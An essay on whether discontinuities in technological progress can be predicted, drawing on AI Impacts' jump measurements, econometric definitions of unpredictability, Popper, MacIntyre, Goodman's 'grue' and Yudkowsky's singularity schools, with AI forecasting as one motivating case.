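# Can Discontinuities Be Predicted?

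## What is a discontinuity, and what does it mean to predict one?

In the study of technological progress, a discontinuity is a sudden advance that raises some measured quantity far above what past progress would have led people to expect. The atomic bomb is a common example. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT per unit of weight, and the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

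Some people argue that nobody can predict a discontinuity, because people can predict only what follows from a trend they understand, and nothing that follows from such a trend is a discontinuity. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what "discontinuity" and "predict" mean, and writers use both words loosely.

People who forecast AI commonly use two methods, extrapolating past capabilities and reasoning from first principles (Erdil, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, 2025). The question matters to them because extrapolation fails at a discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), if advanced AI arrives through a large discontinuity, it will arguably come sooner than predicted and shift more power, and research on how to prepare or get a warning would then deserve more attention than estimates of when present trends reach human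 level.

### Jumps, kinks and steep curves

A metric is any quantity one can plot over time, such as the explosive power of a kilogram of material, the height of the tallest building, or a score on a test. A trend is a regular pattern in a metric's past values. People may merely observe the pattern, or they may understand it, meaning they know why it holds and under what conditions. A break is any departure from the earlier trend. The table below compares a steady trend, two kinds of break, and a curve that many people would mistake for a break.

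| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| Jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 136 | 138 | 140 |
| Kink | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 134 |
| Steep but smooth | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

A jump is a break in a metric's level. For example, a metric might climb 2 units a year, gain 32 in a single year, and then go back to climbing 2 a year. It would then stay 30 units above its old trend line.

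A kink is a break in slope. If the pace of progress rises from 2 units a year to 10 after year 2 and stays there, no single year is astonishing, but the lead over the old trend grows from 8 units in year 3 to 24 in year 5. In the long run, a kink can therefore matter more than a jump. The land speed record had a kink around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, when its pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress when it compared the records with a straight line through the whole series. Jumps and kinks often occur together. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance jumped in 1987, and from about then it also rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

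The last row of the table contains no break. Every number in it comes from one formula, 60 ÷ (6 − year), and someone who had worked out the formula by year 3 could have predicted the 30 and the 60. The curve is a hyperbola, which means that growth speeds up so much that the value approaches infinity at a finite date, here year 6. World economic output over the past 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, as the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out. One could therefore treat the industrial revolution as part of a single trend, or as a break, since it was abrupt on a scale of millennia. The essay prefers to call such growth continuous but fast. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* grants that AI which helped to build better AI might improve explosively, but does not strictly count this as a discontinuity, because each step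 would be only a little faster than the one before.

Writers disagree about whether a kink, a sudden change in the rate of progress, is a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts it as one, while AI Impacts reserves the word for large jumps and records changes of rate separately. The narrower usage is more convenient because it comes with a way to measure discontinuities.

Neither usage matches the mathematical one, in which a function is discontinuous if its value jumps at some point, however small or regular the jump. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, an essay on the vocabulary of AI forecasting, gives two examples to show that discontinuity in this sense has little to do with predictability. The function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer jumps repeatedly, yet anyone with a few data points can extrapolate it. An S-shaped curve never jumps, but it is notoriously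 hard to extrapolate before it starts to bend. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, rightly separates continuity from speed (a very fast rise may be continuous, and a slow one may not), but then describes continuous progress as both smooth and predictable, although neither property implies the other without further argument.

### Counting a jump in years

How large must a jump be? Thirty units means nothing until one knows how fast the metric usually moves. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore converts jumps into years. A researcher takes the last data point before the advance, estimates the rate at which the metric had been rising, works out how many years of progress at that rate the advance equals, and subtracts the years that actually went by. For a metric on a straight line:

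size of the jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

In the jump row of the table, this gives 32 ÷ 2 − 1 = 15 years, because the metric lands 30 units above a trend line that rises 2 units a year. In AI Impacts' own example, a metric at 600 units has been rising by two units a year and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years it took leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. If the trend is exponential, meaning the metric grows by the same percentage every year, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. At 7% a year a metric doubles roughly every decade, so a sudden eightfold increase is three doublings, or about thirty years of progress.

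AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation of it. This label matters because a point that misses the best-guess line through sparse or noisy data is not very surprising.

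Measuring jumps in years of past progress has some odd consequences. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the jump measures zero years. A jump of 30 points equals 15 years of progress on a metric that had been rising by 2 a year, but 300 years on one that had been rising by 0.1, so a large number of years can reflect slow past progress as much as a great invention. The first example of anything is an infinite jump. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number went from zero to one on the first day of production after no earlier progress, and it treats such cases separately.

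The bigger difficulty is the earlier rate, which cannot be determined from the data alone. Suppose a researcher in year 4 of the table's steep row has not spotted the formula. On a straight line from 10 to 30, the metric has been gaining 5 units a year, and the last step is a 5-year discontinuity. On an exponential curve through the same two points, it is a discontinuity of about a year and a half. On the hyperbola, there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts chooses between curves by convention and judgement. Its researchers assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow something else, lean towards the exponential in doubtful cases, and generally recognise a new, faster trend only after two fast steps in a row.

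The answers can differ widely, as they do for the *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858. Its capacity was almost 23,000 tons by the cargo measure then in use, while the largest of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships was under 4,000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses those warships as a stand-in for ships in general, for lack of a longer record. This seems reasonable, since the largest ship of any kind three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size by tonnage and 407 years ahead by weight, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

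The second pair of figures is much lower, but it is little evidence that the ship was close to the trend, because the fitted curve limits how early any ship can be. The warship tonnages fit a curve on which 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a roughly straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage becomes infinite. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any size by 1869, so a ship of 1858 could be at most about 11 years early. A ship ten times as big would have scored about the same.

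It is also unclear which curve a forecaster in the 1850s should have used. AI Impacts knows of no reason why ship sizes should follow a hyperbola, and they must have left it before long, because infinitely large ships did not appear. Grace adds that, by many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. But warship tonnage shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against an exponential trend and none against a hyperbola, which suggests that the exponential was a poor description of the series to begin with.

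The choice of metric also matters. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* measures the same ship by length, which at 211 metres was not quite double that of its predecessors, and finds a discontinuity of about 40 years. This doesn't contradict the tonnage figure, because a ship twice as long with the same proportions has eight times the volume, and length and tonnage have different histories. A claim that the *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity is therefore incomplete without a metric and a curve.

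### Unpredictable for whom?

Prediction needs the same care. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have an exact definition of its opposite. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, call a variable *v* unpredictable relative to an information set *I* if

D(*v* | *I*) = D(*v*)

An information set, *I*, is everything a forecaster knows when making the forecast. D(*v*) is the probability distribution of *v*, meaning the values it might take and the chance of each. D(*v* | *I*) is the distribution once *I* is known. If the two are equal, knowing *I* does not improve the best guess at *v*, the margin of error or the estimated odds of an extreme value. If they differ at all, *v* is at least partly predictable from *I*.

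A gambler who has written down every previous roll of a fair die still gives each face a chance of one in six. Now suppose, in an example from the Oxford Martin School, that a cheat has installed a magnet that makes sixes more likely on his own rolls, and switches it off when your turn comes. The cheat knows whether the magnet is on and adjusts his odds of a six accordingly, while you, unaware of the magnet, still say one in six for the same roll. *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) distinguishes shifts of this sort, which are unanticipated changes in the distribution itself, from ordinary chance and from rare outliers. A break in a trend is a shift of the same kind, since the old odds no longer hold.

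In a grander example from Castle and colleagues, Captain Cook was sailing towards New Zealand, which was unknown to him, on 6 October 1769. A Māori looking out to sea from the shore that day could never have predicted the coming break. An observer on the Moon with a suitable telescope could have predicted it by following the course of Cook's ship, the *Endeavour*, but even this prediction could have been wrong if a hidden rock had wrecked the ship on the way.

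So a break is unpredictable only relative to a body of knowledge. The claim that a break is unpredictable is incomplete unless we add for whom and as of what date.

The definition is also less strict than people tend to assume, because a forecaster's information only has to change the probability of a jump, not make it certain. Suppose a metric jumps in 2% of years, and a forecaster knows nothing that changes her estimate for next year. The jump is unpredictable relative to her information, even though 2% may be exactly the right probability for her to give. If a colleague has seen an engineer's drawings and puts the probability at 60%, the jump is predictable for him in the econometricians' sense, even though there is still a 40% chance that it won't happen.

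### Whether, when, how large, and what

Predicting a break can mean predicting whether it will happen, when it will happen, how large it will be, or what it will consist of. Information that helps predict one of these may be useless for predicting another.

The easiest parts of a prediction to separate are whether a jump will happen and when. If a jump has a 2% chance of happening each year until it occurs, the chance that it comes within a century is about 87%, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that it will come by then but have almost no idea in which decade. Size can also be easier to predict than timing. Castle and colleagues report that seismologists who study how stress builds up along a fault have been getting better at estimating how strong an earthquake will be, but that estimates of its date still have a wide margin of error. For economic breaks, they see very wide margins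 of error on occurrence, timing, direction and magnitude, and they count the financial crisis of 2007–2010 among the cases where neither the timing nor the size was well anticipated.

Predicting what a discontinuity will consist of is different from predicting its date or size, because the possible answers do not lie along a scale. A forecaster can give odds on a date or size without knowing much about the cause, but must be able to describe the possibilities before giving odds on the content. Cook was searching for land, so finding it did not entirely surprise him, although he could not have said what he would find there. The Māori on the shore had no words for many of the things on board the *Endeavour*, including cannons.

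## Does calling something a discontinuity already make it unpredictable?

Written out in steps, the argument that nobody can predict a discontinuity goes like this:

1. A discontinuity departs from the trends we understand.
2. A rational prediction rests on a trend we understand.
3. So if someone rationally predicts a break, the break continues a trend we understand, and it is not a discontinuity.
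4. So nobody can rationally predict a genuine discontinuity.

The word "rational" excludes lucky guesses. Someone who sticks a pin in a calendar may hit the exact day of a stock market crash without having foreseen it.

The argument is better than it may look. To predict anything with good reason, a forecaster needs something that connects what she has seen with what she hasn't, and it is hard to say what that could be except a regularity she expects to continue. If it does continue, the predicted event is one more instance of it. On a graph of daylight, for example, a total solar eclipse is a sharp break, because the light fails in the middle of the day and comes back minutes later. But astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead, so people no longer think of them as departures from the order of nature. Cases like this suggest that an event stops looking like a discontinuity once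 people learn how to predict it.

Some definitions also suggest unpredictability. A report by the US National Academies defines a disruptive technology as one that triggers "sudden and unexpected effects", but also explores ways to forecast such technologies. The effects are presumably unexpected by people who extrapolate, since the report urges forecasters to overcome an "evolutionary bias" towards gradual change. Others could still expect them. If the definition is taken literally, no disruptive technology could be forecast, because a successful forecast would make the effects expected and the technology no longer disruptive.

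Other researchers do not treat surprise as part of the word's meaning. *Forecasting Technology Discontinuities in the ICT Industry* (2015) looks for signals of discontinuities in information and communications technology and asks experts how far those signals help them predict one. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. That measure depends only on the values of the metric, so a 100-year jump is the same size even if everyone expected it. Some definitions of emergence in AI do include unpredictability, and for those the argument is right by definition. For breaks in general, whether the argument is right depends on which trends step 1 refers to.

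### Every trend we understand, or only the one on the graph?

The conclusion follows if step 1 refers to every trend we understand and "trend" covers any regularity, from the orbit of the Moon to the strength of a steel cable. If we can predict only what follows from something we understand, we can't predict an event that follows from nothing we understand. But this is close to saying that we can't foresee what we have no means of foreseeing. It doesn't show how many breaks are like that, and there may not be many.

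Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of the longest suspension bridge. Between 1826 and 1929 the record span grew from 176 metres to 564, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at the old rate. This is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. But the engineers had to settle the span's length before the bridge could be finished, so anyone who had seen the plans and the state of the works could have predicted the jump's size and rough date. If we count what engineers know about plans, steel and building schedules among the trends we understand, the bridge was not a discontinuity.

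The second telegraph cable across the Atlantic also looks like an enormous break on the graph, but the break disappears once we count everything that people understood. By AI Impacts' method, the second cable was nearly as large an improvement on the first as the first had been on sending letters by ship. But the first cable worked extremely badly, while the second performed about as well as a typical high-performance cable of its day. Korzekwa points out that a sensible forecaster would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working, or when someone would pay for the next expedition, instead of relying on a line through the points on a graph.

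Whether a break departs from what we understand also depends on who "we" are. Hendry (2011), in the discussion paper *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, observes that a shift nobody anticipated may be explicable afterwards. So if "we" includes historians looking back, hardly any break departs from what we understand. If "we" means forecasters at the time, the conclusion is only that they cannot use knowledge they lack.

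Suppose instead that step 1 refers only to the trend in the plotted metric, which is much closer to how people who study breaks use the word. Step 1 is then true of the bridge, the cable and every other break, but step 3 no longer follows.

Suppose a stove heats a pan of water by 1°C a minute, starting from 90°C. At sea level, the water starts to boil at minute 10 and stays at 100°C while the heat turns it into steam. A straight line through the earlier readings would predict 110°C at minute 20, which is 10 degrees too high. Anyone who knows the boiling point can predict this kink while the temperature is still rising. The length of the flat stretch is also predictable. Turning boiling water into steam takes about 540 times as much heat as warming the same water by 1°C, so at the same heat the pan will take about 540 minutes, or nine hours, to boil dry.

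This prediction is sound. It rests on something we understand, as step 2 requires, and it describes a departure from the plotted trend, as step 1 requires. The mistake is in step 3, where "trend" means whatever the forecaster relied on, instead of the line on the graph as in step 1. Boiling water produces a kink rather than a large jump, so it is not a discontinuity in the strict sense. But the bridge was a large jump, and someone who predicted it from the plans would have reasoned the same way.

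A defender of the argument could reply that the water never departed from any trend, since it obeyed the laws of physics throughout. That is true if every regularity counts as a trend. The argument is sound on that reading, but it has very little bearing on breaks in graphs. It would have a good deal more if "trend" meant only the plotted trend, but the argument is invalid on that reading.

Nobody on the shore of New Zealand could have foreseen Captain Cook's arrival, but an observer on the Moon could have predicted it from a trend. Someone on the beach keeping a daily tally of European ships in view would have recorded zero every day until the *Endeavour* appeared, and then one. The observer on the Moon would instead extrapolate the ship's position, which changes fairly steadily from day to day, and work out when it would reach the coast. So even if step 2 is right, and every rational prediction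 rests on an understood trend, that trend may be in one quantity and the discontinuity in another.

### Moving the problem back a step

Using another quantity to predict a discontinuity might seem only to postpone the difficulty. Castle and colleagues, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, say that "breaks out" need "breaks in". If one variable depends on another by a fixed formula such as *y* = 2*x*, a sudden shift in *y* must come from a sudden shift in *x*. The forecaster must then predict the shift in *x*, and so on.

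Castle and colleagues use the example of how much money people want to hold. Economists can ordinarily explain this by prices, incomes and the interest people give up by holding money. In 1984 a Banking Act legalised interest on sight deposits, which are accounts that customers can draw on at once. People suddenly gave up less interest by holding money, and the old relationship broke. Castle and colleagues therefore separate information about the regular forces that explain ordinary variation, here prices, incomes and interest rates, from information about the causes of sudden shifts, which may lie in law, politics, technology or war. A forecaster who studied only the regular forces would have had little chance of seeing the break coming. Someone who followed the legislation would have had a much better chance, but that leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the legislation itself.

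Forecasters often don't have to predict the earlier break. It only needs to happen early enough to leave time for a forecast, as a new law or a set of engineers' drawings may well do. Other breaks have no earlier break behind them. In the pan of water, heat arrives at the same rate before and after minute 10, but the temperature stops rising because water responds to heat differently at 100°C. At a threshold like this, a steady cause can have an abrupt effect. A forecaster who knows where the threshold is can predict the break by extrapolating the steady cause.

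The regress is still a serious practical problem because many thresholds are unknown and many laws pass without much notice. But these are gaps in what people know, and the argument was supposed to show that no amount of knowledge would help.

### Predictions without a trend

An example from the philosopher Karl Popper challenges step 2 by suggesting that a rational prediction need not rest on a trend. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, an article about Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes his account of a thread that can carry one pound and snaps when somebody hangs two pounds on it. Popper explains the break with a general law, that threads of this kind break under more than one pound, and a fact about the situation, that the weight was two pounds. He calls such facts initial conditions.

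Popper uses the example to describe how we explain an event that has already happened, but the same deduction can be made before the event. It doesn't require a trend in this thread's behaviour. A record of every earlier weight would show the thread holding each time.

Physicists have made predictions of this sort without earlier measurements to extrapolate from. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from his general theory of relativity that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by about 1.7 seconds of arc. Astronomers tested the prediction during the eclipse of 1919 and found roughly that amount of bending.

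Counting a law of physics as a kind of trend would save step 2, but it again stretches the word "trend" to cover every regularity, so the thread would not have departed from a trend when it snapped.

Popper mainly objected to what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that let us prophesy the future. He thought historicists mistook trends for laws. A law such as the one about threads holds whatever the date or the state of society, whereas a trend lasts only as long as certain conditions do. Karl Marx, for example, saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper replied that we should hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. In his view, historicists fail to imagine the conditions under which their favourite trends would disappear.

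This is why it matters whether people understand a trend or merely observe it. People who have only seen a number go up every year don't know what would stop it, but those who understand why it goes up have some idea. Anyone who understands why the pan warms knows that the warming ends at the boiling point, and that the boiling point depends on air pressure. On a mountain 2,000 metres high, water boils at about 93°C, so the kink would come at minute 3. Step 2 therefore supports the opposite of what the argument needs, because the better people understand a trend, the better they can predict a departure from it.

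Understanding how something works does not always make precise prediction possible. Castle and colleagues quote the volcanologist Stephen Sparks, who wrote in 2003 that eruption forecasting was moving from recognizing patterns to modeling the underlying physics. He added that precise prediction was usually still not possible, and that forecasts had to be expressed as probabilities. But a probabilistic forecast is still a prediction, and volcanologists were improving theirs by relying less on patterns in past data.

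Step 2 is strongest when we have neither a theory nor similar cases to compare. Popper remarked that the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Someone who had watched other caterpillars do so could predict it without knowing any biology. Popper thought that the history of life, or of a human society, was a single process with no other examples. In technology, however, many metrics have recorded breaks, so a forecaster can at least look at how often they happen. Whether the breaks in one technology tell us much about another has to be settled by evidence.

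### Why past data cannot settle the matter

Observing a trend alone cannot show a forecaster whether it will last, however long the run of data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated why with a word he invented, "grue".

A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So if these observations support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally well the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any emerald not examined before that date will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true.

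The form of the definitions does not favour green over grue. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains Goodman's answer to the objection that grue is a trick because its definition contains a date and the ordinary meaning of green does not. Goodman added the word "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the one with a date in it.

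Norton does not think this makes induction hopeless. The two pairs of words are perfectly symmetrical only when we ignore most of what we know, and in realistic cases other facts distinguish them. Emeralds, for instance, owe their colour to traces of chromium or vanadium, and there is no reason why these should absorb light differently depending on when somebody first examines the stone. Norton thinks the problem is the bare rule that past cases of any pattern confirm the pattern in general.

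People knew about the weakness of that rule long before Goodman. Norton quotes the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1874 that a law which has never failed up to a certain point "may then suddenly break down". For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. Someone who had only seen these forty primes would confidently expect the next value to be prime too. But at *n* = 40 the formula gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. You can use a little algebra to find exactly where the formula fails, even though there is no sign of the failure in the forty primes before it.

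Extrapolating a line on a graph applies the same bare rule. In the pan of water, the readings from 90°C to 99°C fit both a line that keeps rising and a line that goes flat at 100°C. More readings before minute 10 or a better thermometer would not help, because the two lines are identical until then. A forecaster needs to know something about water to choose between them.

Technological forecasters face a less artificial version of this problem. The LessWrong article *technological forecasting* notes that nobody can tell an exponential curve from the early part of a logistic one, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The table below compares a metric that doubles every year with one that starts by doubling but has a ceiling of 1,000.

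| Year | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | 506 | 970 |

After five years the difference is about 3%, which a little noise in the data would hide. By year 15 one figure is more than thirty times the other. The article concludes that anyone extrapolating an exponential has to consider all the mechanisms that might curtail the growth, which means trying to understand it.

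Korzekwa notes that when aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, steamships had been getting faster for decades, but it was unclear whether the trend was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear overall, which meant ships would have needed another 500 years to match the first flight. Forecasters at the time could reasonably have thought the trend was exponential, which would have made the aeroplane's lead much smaller. So people could not agree on the size of the discontinuity until they had data from after it.

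Grue supports neither people who expect breaks nor those who expect trends to continue, because past data alone favour neither. Preferring simple curves is sensible, but that preference comes from the forecaster rather than the data, and both curves in the table are simple. Step 2 probably sounds plausible because extrapolation feels neutral, as if it needed no further reasons. But extrapolation is rational only if there is some reason to think that the conditions behind the trend will persist, and we can have the same kind of reason to think that they will not.

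### Taking the date of a break from a trend

One part of the argument still holds. Someone who expects a break whose timing nobody can foresee cannot also use a trend to estimate its date, because a trend that gave a good estimate would make the timing foreseeable.

The same restriction applies to anything beyond the break. Suppose a metric stands at 100 and rises 2 units a year. On this trend, it will reach 140 in year 20. If an unforeseen jump of 30 units occurs in the first few years, it will reach 140 in year 5. A forecaster who thinks such a jump quite likely should not predict year 20, although she may give it as the date if no jump occurs.

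People do combine discontinuity and unpredictability, as Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The "singularity" is a drastic change that might follow the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky divides those who write about it into three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a strong one.

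| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | It follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | To know what such minds would do we would need to be as smart, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
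| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still | The feedback leads to a rapid surge to superintelligence, not necessarily along a smooth exponential |

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, that nobody can make predictions about that period, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, that progress by then would be much faster than the old trend.

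Yudkowsky is right about this case, but the conflict arises only if the forecaster extends the trend past the break. A forecaster could consistently use Moore's law to estimate when smarter-than-human AI will arrive and say that nobody can predict what happens next. The estimate may still be wrong, since it assumes that such AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power and that no break will disturb the trend before then.

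The strong claim about an intelligence explosion is also interesting because it bases its prediction of a break on a mechanism. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The threshold is an average of one. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others, a single improvement would lead to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process would die out. At 0.99 the total would be a hundred. At 1.01 it would keep growing until it met some physical limit. A forecaster who could measure this number and see it approaching one would have reason to predict a break, even if every earlier metric of AI progress had risen smoothly. Yudkowsky asserts that the number exceeds one for minds that can improve themselves, but his post gives no way to measure it and no date for the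 break.

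## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

A forecaster could have predicted the kink in the pan of water, or the record span of the George Washington Bridge, from things that somebody already knew. Many breaks in technology depend on a discovery instead, and until someone makes it there are no plans to inspect. Popper thought that this set a logical limit to forecasting. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where it has five steps:

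1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who concluded from population growth and finite resources that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. People avoided this by learning things about growing food, managing land and limiting births that Malthus could not have known. This is a fair example of discoveries breaking a trend, but weaker evidence that nobody could have allowed for them. Farmers had improved their methods before, so Malthus could have assigned some probability to further improvements without knowing what they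 would be.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, uses the internet as an example. If people in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

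### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

Popper admitted that this remark was not a proof. He claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he eventually published his proof in *The Open Universe* (1982).

Suppose a computer needs ten hours to solve a problem, and we want it to predict the answer within six hours. It could work through its own future steps, but this would take as long as solving the problem, so the prediction would come too late. If it found a shortcut that gave the answer in six hours, it would have solved the problem sooner, not predicted the solution. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that exchange results, and so to whole societies.

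The proof applies only to predictions a system makes about itself. A second computer, twice as fast, could run the same program in five hours and produce the same output five hours before the first. Similarly, in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly worked out a method of encryption that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found independently in 1977. Cocks could have predicted the content of their discovery in full, but only because he had already made it. Popper's conclusion therefore still holds for humanity as a whole, though it need not hold for any one laboratory or country.

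The proof also allows less detailed predictions. After six hours, the slow computer may be able to report that it has four hours left and that the answer will be a whole number below 1,000.

McDonough traces the second step to a different source, Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too messy for confident long-term predictions. This would make the growth of knowledge hard to predict, but for much the same reason as the weather. Relying on this belief also risks circularity, because in *The Open Universe: An Argument for Indeterminism* Popper uses the limits of prediction to argue that the world isn't like a clock. The argument about predictors supports the step better, since it would hold even if the world were like a clock.

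### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub. Giving that description amounts to inventing the wheel, so the invention is no longer a future event that can be predicted.

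The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that MacIntyre counted such "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. Another is that people cannot predict some of their own future actions.

The example works so well because most of the difficulty with the wheel is in having the idea, whereas with other inventions it is in making the idea work. The word "television" dates from 1900, decades before anyone could buy a set, and the people who used it then did not invent television by describing it. Even with the wheel, someone could have predicted what the invention would do without saying what it would be. Somebody tired of dragging stones, for example, could have predicted that people would find a way to move a heavy load with one ox instead of ten.

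MacIntyre had earlier drawn a much broader conclusion from unpredictability. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that the subjects of the social sciences lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this, pointing out that it would rule out scientific prediction of anything social. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought its argument did not need unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help to make those events what they are. The wheel example cannot support a conclusion as broad as MacIntyre's, because a transport planner can predict Monday's rush hour quite well without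 foreseeing any new concept.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher makes a narrower claim about science in *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012). He sees no inherent difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, but thinks we cannot predict its details, because anyone who could would be able to make the discovery now. Often we lack even the concepts needed to describe it. The ancients knew swords well, but they did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and could not have understood either fact if told. For the same reason, we cannot list all the questions that later scientists will ask.

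Rescher connects this with a general trade-off between detail and security. We may estimate that a tree is about 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30, and be absolutely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. The same is true of predictions about science. The prediction that doctors will learn something new about cancer is very safe but of little use. Useful predictions fall between the very safe and the very detailed.

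He also suggests that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, partly because unpredictability is part of what makes an innovation important. This is true of some discoveries. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the germ. They fell ill, recovered, and later survived a dose that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Nobody had set out to find this. But an unforeseen discovery can make later ones foreseeable, at least in outline. Once people knew about Pasteur's result, they could look for vaccines against other diseases, and some of these vaccines were very important without being a surprise. The polio vaccine of 1955, for example, had been the goal of a public campaign for years.

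### What follows from a definition

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by his definition of future knowledge. If future knowledge means what people will know later but don't know now, then we don't know any of it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, the definition doesn't show that there will be any future knowledge, or rule out successfully predicting what people will come to accept.

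The objection is logically sound, although Mises Wire grants that people in the past learned a great many things nobody anticipated, and that this will probably continue. The reason to expect it to continue is that it has happened so often before, so the belief that science will surprise us is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge, based on a trend.

Predicting that people will know something is also different from knowing it oneself. In 1900 nobody knew the thousandth decimal of π, because the longest calculation, by William Shanks, had stopped at the 707th. A mathematician could still have predicted that someone would eventually work it out, and given each digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance. People reached the thousandth decimal in 1949, and it is a 9. The mathematician could have given odds on the content of the discovery because she could list every possible answer in advance,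 which she could not have done for the wheel or the carbon in the sword.

So it matters what kind of knowledge one is trying to predict. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) refers to Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger's defence of prediction in the social sciences, which emphasises this point.

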